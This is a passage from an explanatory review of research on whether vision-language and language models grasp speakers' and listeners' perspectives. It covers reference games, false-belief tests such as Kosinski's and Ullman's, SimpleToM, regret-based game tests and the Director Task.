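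The patches sometimes call for the reasoning that the RSA model describes. In one round, "orange" could apply to two patches, but a speaker would more likely have called one of them "red", so the other was the better choice. All four LLaVA models chose the wrong patch. The errors on the grids look like a different problem, one that a theory of the speaker's mind would not have solved. The models failed to distinguish whether "right" referred to a place inside a grid or to one of the three grids. One player wrote "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", which described a square inside the left-hand grid, and all eight models whose answers Junker and colleagues list chose the grid on the right. More generally, the models tended to repeat whichever position word occurred in the dialogue.

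Junker and colleagues did not separate descriptions that fit only one item from those that require thinking about what else the speaker might have said. Qwen's 87.5 per cent therefore measures its understanding of colour descriptions in general, and how much of that score depends on pragmatic inference is unknown. The human partners also had an advantage, because they could ask the speaker to clarify.

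### "Mine" and "yours", "this" and "that"

The choice of some words depends on who is speaking, even when the picture stays the same. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. The participant plays the child who is speaking and chooses one of four messages to say which object one of the children prefers. In one version, the messages combine "I prefer" or "You prefer" with "mine" or "yours", and an object belongs to whichever child it is near. In another, the objects are identical and the choice is between "this one" and "that one". A control version uses ordinary nouns such as "boat".

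Dong and colleagues tested 360 people and seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3-27B. The people saw a speech bubble and lines of gaze, while the models received a picture with a green square around the target and a text prompt. The prompt named the speaker and the person whose preference it was, and stated who owned the object or how near it was. Most of the models did nearly as well as people on nouns. On "mine" and "yours", people were right 93 per cent of the time and the best model, Llama-4-Scout, 85.7 per cent. On "this" and "that", people were right 83 per cent of the time and the best model, GPT-4o, 70.2 per cent. The four smaller models were close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

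The researchers removed information one piece at a time to see what the models relied on. Without the statement of ownership in the prompt, every model got many more of the "mine" and "yours" items wrong. Making the green squares uninformative had hardly any effect as long as the text remained, so the models were mostly getting the scene from the prompt rather than the picture. When the researchers removed the line telling the model which child's viewpoint to adopt, the three strongest models got worse and the others barely changed, which suggests that the weaker ones had not been using it.

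The researchers then told the three strongest models to consider step by step who was speaking, whose preference it was and who owned the object. With these instructions, the models came close to human accuracy on "mine" and "yours". The prompt already contained these facts, so the instructions added only a procedure for using them. On "this" and "that", similar instructions mainly reduced mistakes between "I" and "you", and the models still confused near and far. Dong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to spatial reasoning, and they caution that this kind of multiple-choice task does not measure theory of mind.

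### Learning from earlier rounds of a conversation

Names that partners have settled on, like Ruth and Omar's "the thimble", can be hard for an outsider to follow. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLM can pick up such names from the conversation. They used ten games in which groups of people had described 12 tangrams, abstract figures built from a few geometric pieces, over six rounds. The model saw the figures, labelled A to L, and read a description. Its score was the probability it gave to the correct letter, so guessing would score 8.3 per cent. The four open-weight models tested were Gemma 3 27B, Kimi VL A3B, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B and Llama 3.2 11B.

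With no earlier conversation, the models did only slightly better than chance. When they had seen the preceding rounds of the same game, they reached about 80 per cent. With rounds from other games instead, they reached only 30 to 50 per cent. They also did badly when the researchers kept the right game but deleted every earlier mention of the target figure. To do well, the models needed to see how that particular group had referred to that figure. People who read the transcripts did well from the start.

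This is a large effect, but it may not show much understanding of the descriptions. The models' input included the correct letter after each earlier description, whereas people learned only whether their own choice had been right. Each figure also kept its letter throughout, so a model could find similar wording in the earlier text and repeat the letter that followed, without connecting the words to the figure. The errors give some support to this reading, because the descriptions that were hard for people were often not the ones that were hard for the models. With the rounds in their original order, the correlation between the models' accuracy and people's on individual descriptions was between 0.10 and 0.27, while two halves of the human group correlated at 0.42.

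Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, found no such dependable improvement in large vision-language models (LVLMs). They used conversations from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched photographs of dogs and baskets over four rounds. Nobody had published the transcripts, so the models could not have trained on them. In each round, the model read the transcript, looked at 13 numbered photographs and had to list, in order, the ten that the pair had discussed. The numbering changed between rounds.

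The students never made a mistake, and they used about half as many words in the second round as in the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o averaged between 46 and 77 per cent correct, depending on the round and the objects, and none of the three open-weight models exceeded 43 per cent. The students could question each other, so their perfect score is a hard standard for someone who only listens in. A 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, which used other materials, provides a fairer one. Human overhearers in that experiment got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. The models did not improve consistently across rounds. GPT-4o gained 1.9 points per round on baskets and 3.4 on dogs if it started with the first round, but its gains were not statistically significant if it started later. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B lost 2.3 points per round on baskets.

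Wang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time for GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL-32B. Giving a model the correct answers after each round did not help, and neither did keeping the photographs in the same order. Showing GPT-4o all four transcripts together lowered its accuracy in the later rounds by 14 to 26 points. Giving the models one object's description at a time raised first-round accuracy on dogs by 15.8 points for GPT-4o and 13.4 for Qwen. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from following a long transcript, and some remains even when the model has only one description.

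The tangram models had both correct answers and fixed labels, a combination that Wang and colleagues did not try. If those models were mainly matching words to labels, their advantage should disappear when either condition is missing, which is roughly what happened with the dogs and baskets. The two studies also used different models and pictures, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

### What two people could share and what they do share

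The MapTask is a collection of recorded conversations in which one person, the giver, guides another, the follower, along a route. Each has a map that the other cannot see, and a landmark may be missing from one map or appear twice on the other. In one conversation, the giver's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows one. The giver says "the parked van" to mean the upper one, but the follower takes it to mean the lower one.

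Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, used 13,077 referring expressions from 128 of these conversations, with annotations of what each person took each expression to mean. The model reads the conversation with one expression marked and answers yes or no to whether the two people currently understand it in the same way. They do in 72.1 per cent of cases. In most of the others, the pair have not settled the matter yet, and only 239 are outright misunderstandings. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2025, and varied what it received along with the conversation:

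| Added to the conversation | Shared interpretations recognised | Non-shared interpretations recognised | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Images of both maps | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| Landmark names, as text | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| Differences between the maps, as text | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
| Blank images | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
| Maps with unrelated landmarks | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

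The maps raised overall accuracy from 61.4 to 73.7 per cent, but a model that always answered "yes" would score 72.1. Most of the gain came from answering "yes" more often, and the model caught fewer of the cases in which the two people did not yet understand each other.

The information on the maps must be what makes the model say "yes" more often, whether it is given as images or as text. Text about the real maps produced almost the same shift as the images did. Even a written account of how the maps differed, which might have signalled possible misunderstandings, pushed the model towards "yes". The shift doesn't come from simply having an image, because the model said "yes" far less often with blank images, or with maps showing the wrong landmarks, than with no image. Its 91 per cent on non-shared interpretations with blank images doesn't show skill, since it was answering "no" to nearly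 everything.

A landmark's presence on both maps is reasonable evidence that the two people mean the same thing, because they usually do, but it is a mistake to let this outweigh the conversation, where they confirm or correct what they mean. Li and colleagues found that a longer stretch of conversation improved the model's balance between shared and non-shared interpretations about half as much when it had the maps as when it did not. With both maps, the model's calibration also worsened on non-shared interpretations, where it mattered most. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on these grew from 0.235 to 0.403.

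Not every model shifted towards "yes" when it received the maps. Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B did, but Qwen3-VL-4B's share of "yes" answers fell from 36.8 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The models were also judging a conversation they weren't part of, and a model that misjudges other people's understanding might still choose its own words well. Of the tests so far, however, this one comes closest to requiring theory of mind, because a model can't answer reliably without distinguishing between two people's interpretations.

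### Evidence that models do use the visual context

A model's word probabilities can reveal a sensitivity that its answers hide. In an experiment from 2025, McGee, Du and colleagues, in *Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers*, measured surprisal, which is high when a model finds a word improbable:

$$\text{surprisal}(x) = -\log_2 p(x \mid \text{context})$$

The pictures showed four objects, and the text was an instruction such as "point to the big hammer". A person would expect "big" if there were also a small hammer, and would find it odd if there were only one hammer. Two older models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, followed this pattern. In LLaVA, "hammer" had 2.77 bits more surprisal when the picture contained a single hammer. Each extra bit halves the probability the model gives a word, so "hammer" was about one-seventh as probable in that case.

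A simpler explanation is that two hammers in a picture make the word "hammer" more likely. McGee and colleagues checked this by removing "big". "Point to the hammer" is ambiguous when there are two, so a pragmatic reader should find it more surprising than when there is only one. Its surprisal was lower in both models. Another check, which favoured pragmatics, used a picture of a big hammer, a small hammer and two identical big corks, so that hammers and corks were equally common. "The big cork", which fits two objects, had 2.23 bits more surprisal than "the big hammer" in LLaVA and 2.77 more in InstructBLIP. The models' predictions seem to partly reflect whether a phrase singles something out, but the number of objects of each kind can override this.

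In a separate experiment, the models wrote the descriptions themselves. GPT-4o used a size word for 64.4 per cent of targets when the picture contained the same object in another size, and for 25.9 per cent when it did not. Its use of colour words, which would not have told the two objects apart, hardly changed (52.5 against 50.0 per cent), so it was not simply saying more about crowded pictures. This is the clearest positive result on descriptions. It is still consistent with the RefOI figures, because GPT-4o left out the size word in over a third of the cases that called for one, though it may have given the object's position in some of those. LLaVA showed no significant difference, and InstructBLIP produced no size words at all. Both had shown some sensitivity in their probabilities, but a tendency too weak to change the most probable word does not appear in the written description.

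Results on ignorance implicatures are more mixed. A speaker who says "at least four apples" suggests that she does not know the exact number. Cho and Maeng (2025), in *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*, showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro eight boxes, four of which visibly contained apples. Either all the boxes were open, or two were closed and might have held more. The models judged whether "four", "at least four" or "more than three" was appropriate. If the models connect "at least" with not knowing, they should accept "at least four" more readily when some boxes are closed.

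Both models accepted "at least four" more often than "more than three", which shows that they are sensitive to the wording. The closed boxes had a weaker and less consistent effect. Gemini accepted both phrases slightly more often when boxes were closed, but the overall effect of the picture was not significant. For GPT-4o, two of Cho and Maeng's analyses gave opposite results on whether the closed boxes made "at least" more or less acceptable. GPT-4o did accept plain "four" more often when every box was open, as a careful person would. The experiment included no human participants, and a yes-or-no judgment of a sentence is indirect evidence of what a model infers about the speaker.

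### What captions leave out

These failures might have little to do with listeners. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. Someone captioning a photograph will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because nobody has asked where the cat is. Such captions give a model few examples of the language it would need to tell two cats apart by their position.

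Kamath and colleagues searched the captions for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. In LAION, a collection of two billion images with text from the web, they estimate that about 0.1 per cent of captions really describe a spatial relation. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 per cent. To test whether people omit such things out of habit, they had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. These are the percentages of captions that contained each kind of information:

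| Instructions to the caption writers | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the COCO dataset, which request none of these | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Those of the PixMo dataset, which request positions and counts | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions that request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People can evidently supply the missing information when somebody wants it. The evidence on whether larger models overcome the bias is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The scaling evidence comes from 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which matches images with captions and does not write text. With more data and computation, these models improved at counting, barely improved at negation, and did not improve on position or time. But on the same test of spatial words, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5 per cent and GPT-4o 91.5, compared with 100 for people. Negation was harder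 for GPT-4o, which scored 22.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1 had the highest negation score, 64.7 per cent. Google and OpenAI have not published the training data for these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale, better captions or something else made the difference.

Reporting bias would explain why the LLaVA models neglect position in their descriptions, and perhaps some of the trouble with grids and with "this" and "that". It explains GPT-4o's results in RefOI less well. GPT-4o chose the right spatial word 91.5 per cent of the time in the spatial test, but its descriptions left more than half of its listeners unable to find the object when there were others of its kind. Some of that difference may come from cluttered photographs, since the spatial test used tidy pictures of two household objects, but being able to choose the word "left" is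 evidently not enough to make a model use it when a listener needs it. A shortage of detail in captions also wouldn't explain why GPT-4o is so wordy. Ma and colleagues suggest that training on AI feedback may encourage long descriptions, as in MiniCPM-V, which was trained that way. In the MapTask, Qwen3-VL-8B made mistakes although it had the relevant facts in plain text.

The two explanations also overlap, since caption writers leave things out partly because they don't know who will read the caption or why. To separate them, researchers could train a model on captions rich in position, number and negation but still written for nobody in particular, then run RefOI again. If listeners found the objects about as often as they do from human descriptions, the model would not have needed a representation of the listener for this task. Kamath and colleagues have tried this training only on a small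 scale and only for counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. Training on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7 per cent.

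## Testing beliefs about beliefs in text, and what a pass shows

A model that fails a test with photographs may have misread the photographs. In a text test, the story states what happened, so a wrong answer is better evidence about how the model handles the characters' beliefs. Much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind concerns text tests. Some of the models below also accept images, but here they receive only text.

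### A false-belief item and its controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used 40 tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences in separate runs. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. The right answer is "popcorn", which checks that the model followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of. The right answer is "chocolate", which tests whether the model can predict her belief. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 gave the right word in all 1,000 attempts at each sentence.

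A model could do this without considering Sam. It might repeat the label whenever a story mentions somebody reading one, or assume that the character in such a story is wrong. Kosinski therefore added three controls in which Sam's belief is true: she looks inside before reading the label, the label says "popcorn", or a cousin she trusts tells her what the bag contains. In all three, she should tell her friend about popcorn. ChatGPT-4 gave that answer 88.5 per cent of the time when she had looked inside, and more than 99 per cent of the time in the other two.

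He also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, in case a model favoured one of the words. That makes eight stories with two sentences each, and a model solves the task only if it completes all 16 sentences correctly. A model choosing between the two words at random would solve the task about once in 65,000 tries. Half of the 40 tasks follow this pattern, and the other half involve an object that somebody moves, like Sally's marble.

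### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

An early version of the paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), did not include the true-belief controls. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 solved about 40 per cent of the tasks and its successor of January 2022 solved 70 per cent. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) recounts that davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022, solved 93 per cent, which put it level with nine-year-olds. Nobody had trained these models to attribute beliefs. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, because text often describes people whose beliefs differ.

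Kosinski released the first version in February 2023, and in the same month Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories and changed details that ought to change the answer. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Ullman then measured how probable GPT-3.5 considered each answer about the character's belief:

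| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The same | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label | The same | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The same | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
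| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | The same | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The same | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

The mistake about Mark is the most revealing, because Mark knows the answer from his own action. The model seems to have applied the usual plot, in which somebody looks in the wrong place, to whoever the question named. The changes to the story still had some effect. When Ullman had the model complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her transparent bag, loves eating, "popcorn" was the more likely word.

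*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that a model's failure on a few tasks does not prove that it can solve none, or show how many it can solve. Ullman had anticipated this objection. He argued that if a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and call it 99 per cent successful, because the failure suggests that it never learned to multiply.

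Kosinski's own revision confirmed Ullman's criticism of davinci-003. With the true-belief controls, reworded stories and the rule that all 16 answers must be right, the model's score fell from 93 to 20 per cent. ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks under the same conditions, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, so it had much less of the weakness Ullman had found.

### Stress tests and a comparison with people

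Shapira and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that models again failed on altered items, and that Shapira and colleagues attributed the models' earlier successes to shallow heuristics. In one item, a hard drive holds audio files but is labelled "video files". A new engineer finds the drive, her boss tells her to ignore the label, and she then reads it. She should believe that the drive holds audio.

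Hu, Sosa and Ullman think this item is flawed because the word "confusingly" leads any reader to expect that somebody will be confused. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it followed that cue. Shapira and colleagues themselves suspected that models trained to be cooperative give too much weight to the label because the story mentions it. If so, the models reach the wrong answer by applying something like Grice's maxim of Relation.

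*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with human participants. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. On altered versions like Ullman's, people's scores dropped too, though the models did significantly worse than people. This weakens Ullman's assumption that such changes are trivial for anyone with theory of mind, but he can still cite the gap between people and models.

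Results on nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally believes, are just as mixed. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite one study from 2023 in which accuracy fell with each added level of nesting, and another from 2024 in which GPT-4 did better than people on questions with six levels.

Rerunning Ullman's eight items on a 2026 model would show little, because the items have been public since 2023 and the model may have trained on them. More useful evidence on recent models comes from new stories with the same structure, in which the reader knows something that a character doesn't. Models from 2024 and 2025 are nearly always right about what such a character knows, but they do much worse when they have to apply that information.

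### SimpleToM: knowing, predicting and judging

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, the chips in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket cashier. Gu and colleagues had language models generate 3,600 stories in ten kinds of everyday situation, and kept only those that three human annotators all considered valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see through a Pringles can.

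Each story comes with three separate questions. Does Mary know about the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? And, given that she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including these:

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
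|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 10 or 15 per cent is far too low to come from guessing. These models consistently called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she had known about the mould. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both of the harder questions.

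In another experiment, Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about what Mary knows into the prompt before asking what she would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on predicting her action, and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judging whether her action was reasonable. The reminder contained only what the model could already work out, so many of its errors came from failing to use that knowledge without a reminder. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and it still got only 42.2 per cent of the judgments about reasonableness right.

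Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without addressing whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

Some of the gap may arise because the situations are presented as written stories. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that readers expect whatever a writer mentions to matter. Someone who reads about mouldy chips may expect the mould to come up again, whereas a shopper watching Mary would not be thinking about it. The word "reasonable" is also loose, and a model might call an action unreasonable because it ends badly. This ambiguity would not explain the mistakes about what Mary will do, however, and people who answered all three questions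 were more consistent than the models. Accuracy also varied a great deal between situations. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about health products, perhaps because safety training has made them more careful with that subject.

### What "present" and "only simulated" could mean

Kosinski reasoned that if a model passes the tests psychologists give to children, either it has theory of mind or the tests do not measure theory of mind. Ullman accepts neither conclusion. He argues that when people judge whether something has a mind, they also consider how it works. A stranger who says "have a nice day" deserves a reply, but a recording triggered by a motion sensor doesn't, even though the words are the same. A test could therefore be valid for children but not for a language model.

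Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose that people observe an action $A$ and attribute a mental state $M$ to the person who performed it, using some computation $f$. A model that reads about the same action arrives at its own answer $M'$ by a computation $f'$:

$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the answers match ($M' = M$), while studies that deny it mostly use altered items to argue that the computation is different ($f' \neq f$). Both can be right about the same model, because different computations can produce the same answers.

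They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead shows that it recognises its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising its reflection, but the test would still be a good one for animals.

A model can also have theory of mind in the sense that it uses what it attributes to others to decide what to do. The meaning of "only simulated" depends on which of these senses we use. If matching answers are enough, a model that reliably gives them has theory of mind, and calling it simulated adds nothing. Kosinski cites Alan Turing for the view that the distinction makes no practical difference. If theory of mind requires a particular computation, it is simulated when the right answers come from something else, such as familiar plots.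 If it requires using those attributions, it is simulated when a model can report that Mary knows nothing about the mould but still expects her to complain about it.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters became accurate on these benchmarks after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but their written reasoning shrank to short, less meaningful text. A 7-billion-parameter model, however, learned to write out who believed what. These results are some evidence, but not proof, that a model can answer correctly without tracking beliefs, since the small models could have tracked them internally without writing anything down. They do show that a high score is possible without reasoning that anyone can read and check.

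Hu, Sosa and Ullman want tests to focus on the computation. The best objection is that nobody knows what the human computation is. They list several accounts: people may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a judgment. Until psychologists settle on one, there is no agreed human computation $f$ to compare a model with. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also argue that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method. In reinforcement learning, systems with and without an explicit model of their surroundings can behave the same way, so requiring an explicit model would exclude some systems despite their identical behaviour.

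Hu, Sosa and Ullman reply that no list of behaviours could cover everything theory of mind is for. They recommend tests that keep the same principle but change the situation. In one such benchmark, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then must predict what the character will do when the short way is through a hole in a barrier. This is good advice even for a developer who doesn't care whether the computation is human, because the developer still needs to know whether the model's method will carry over to new listeners. A test of this kind can show that even if nobody knows what $f$ is.

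### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

For pragmatic control, use matters most. If a VLM can report that Ruth cannot see the tiny cup but still calls the middle-sized one "the middle cup", its knowledge has done her no good. Riemer and colleagues consider most benchmarks "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict other people, which they call literal theory of mind. They use "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt to a partner, and they measure it by regret, the reward that a player misses over $T$ rounds:

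$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is what the player earned in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best possible strategy against that partner would have earned.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Random play averages 0 points per round and the best strategy scores 1, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

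| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| A simple learning program, with no language model | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's next move more than 90% of the time but played little better than at random. The DeepSeek model played almost perfectly, though it often predicted the wrong move. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting well nor playing well implies the other. The DeepSeek model's success was also narrow, since its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent that responded to its moves.

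The most serious problem with this argument comes from one of Riemer and colleagues' own experiments. They told Llama 3 70B what the opponent's next move would be, which is the most useful information theory of mind could have provided, and it still lost 0.238 points per round, nearly three times as much as the simple program. The model must have had trouble working out the best response from the pay-offs and the long record of earlier rounds, and Riemer and colleagues trace the difficulty to reasoning over long contexts. High regret can therefore have causes unrelated to theory of mind. They answer that anyone deciding whether to let a model act needs to know how well it acts, whatever the cause. That is a good reason to measure regret, but regret still does not measure theory of mind alone.

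Newer models have closed some of this gap. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The program adapted to the player over 150 rounds. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, which did not differ significantly from the score of the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 (2025) averaged 18.5, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

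Good play in these games, though, does not always come from good predictions. With the same instruction to predict first, DeepSeek's average rose from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with worse-than-chance predictions. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being harder to predict.

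Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game that is closer to choosing words for a listener. Two players, both run by the same model, each have a profession, and they try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each profession has one word that suits it, another word loosely fits both, and the last is a common word unrelated to either. What they should pick depends on what they know:

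| What the players know | Word they should both pick |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | The one that loosely fits both |
| Only one knows the other's profession | The one that suits the less informed player |
| Neither knows the other's profession | The unrelated one |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model of 2026, made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models did so in about 20 to 30 per cent of games. They usually failed because the better-informed player picked a word that the partner had no reason to choose. Omar would make the same mistake if he offered Ruth "the small cup" and meant one she cannot see. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the partner's knowledge.

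Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is impressive, but the model also generated the ten scenarios, so the words may suit its associations better than other models'. The expected answer when neither player knows anything is also debatable, since a player might guess the partner's profession from the list.

### How to read a reported pass

Anyone who reads that a model has passed a theory-of-mind test can check the following:

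- Contamination. Find out when the items became public and when the model's training data ends. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tasks taken from earlier studies were probably in GPT-4's training data. New stories are safer, but they can still follow an old plot. Developers of closed models may also train on items that researchers have submitted, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman call "training away" the failures. They recommend open models that stay fixed.
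- Altered items. Look for changes that ought to reverse the answer, such as a transparent bag, and for scores from people on the same versions. If people also do badly, the item may be testing memory or reading.
- Control items. See whether the test includes true beliefs and whether the model must get a whole set right. A model that always repeated the label would answer half of Kosinski's questions about Sam's belief correctly and still fail the task.
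- Prompt wording. Check whether the result survives small changes, and whether the prompt told the model to consider what others know. Ullman had to correct one of his results because an extra space before a sentence had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. A model that needs a reminder in the test will probably need one in use.
- Later action. See whether the model does anything with its answer when nobody asks about the belief along the way. In the cup scene, a model that says Ruth can't see the tiny cup should also pass her the middle-sized one when she asks for "the small cup".

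## Testing whether a model acts on what another person can see

The Director Task turns the scene with Ruth, Omar and the cups into an experiment. In the version that Boaz Keysar and colleagues ran in 2000, a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots. The director gives the instructions but can't see into some of the slots because their backs are closed. The procedure makes clear that the director will ask only for objects both people can see. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is in a blocked slot, reaching for that candle counts as an egocentric error.

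Adults make this error too. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003), Keysar, Lin and Barr accept that six-year-olds can tell their own mental states from other people's, but argue that even adults do not reliably use this ability to interpret what others do. In a similar experiment from 2004, children aged six on average reached for the wrong object 52 per cent of the time, and adults 24 per cent.

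### Theory of mind or attention

Participants might also succeed by ignoring whatever is in the blocked slots, without thinking about the director at all. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, tested this with a new version of the task and found that selective attention alone is enough for the best possible score. Pragmatic measures in the same experiment showed that people do represent the director's mental states, but a good score doesn't prove that a participant used theory of mind. Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014), in *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task?*, put a camera in the director's place to test a related account, that participants keep track of where the objects are rather than what anyone sees.

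One way to separate the two is to remove the director and keep the rule. *Seeing Through Other Eyes* describes a condition with the same shelf, in which participants have to ignore anything in a slot with a grey background. In two experiments from 2010, adults made more errors with a director than with a rule that excluded the same objects. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) likewise found that the error rate depends on whether participants need to take another person's perspective. If the same objects are harder to ignore when a person is involved, attention can't be the whole explanation.

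The director's script may also cause some of the errors. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compared scripted with unscripted speakers and argues that Keysar's critical instructions were uncooperative. Speakers who know that something is out of their sight usually say more, as they did with the curtains in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues. A listener who expects this has some reason to take a short description at face value, so what looks like an egocentric error may be a sensible guess about a speaker who says less than expected.

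### What someone sees and how it looks to them

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object, and Level 2 is judging how it looks from where they are. A participant needs only Level 1 to interpret "the small candle", but needs Level 2 to interpret "the candle on the left" if the director sits opposite, because her left is the participant's right.

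Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 a Director Task on a four-by-four grid. They analysed instructions using words such as "topmost" or "leftmost" from the director's point of view. The best model, o3, chose the right object 97 per cent of the time when no object hidden from the director fitted the description, and 37 per cent when one did. GPT-4o fell from 45 to 13 per cent. The models did better when text characters replaced the picture, but the pattern was similar, so poor vision doesn't explain it. The prompt also stated that the user wanted an item "that they can see", which should have ruled out the hidden objects.

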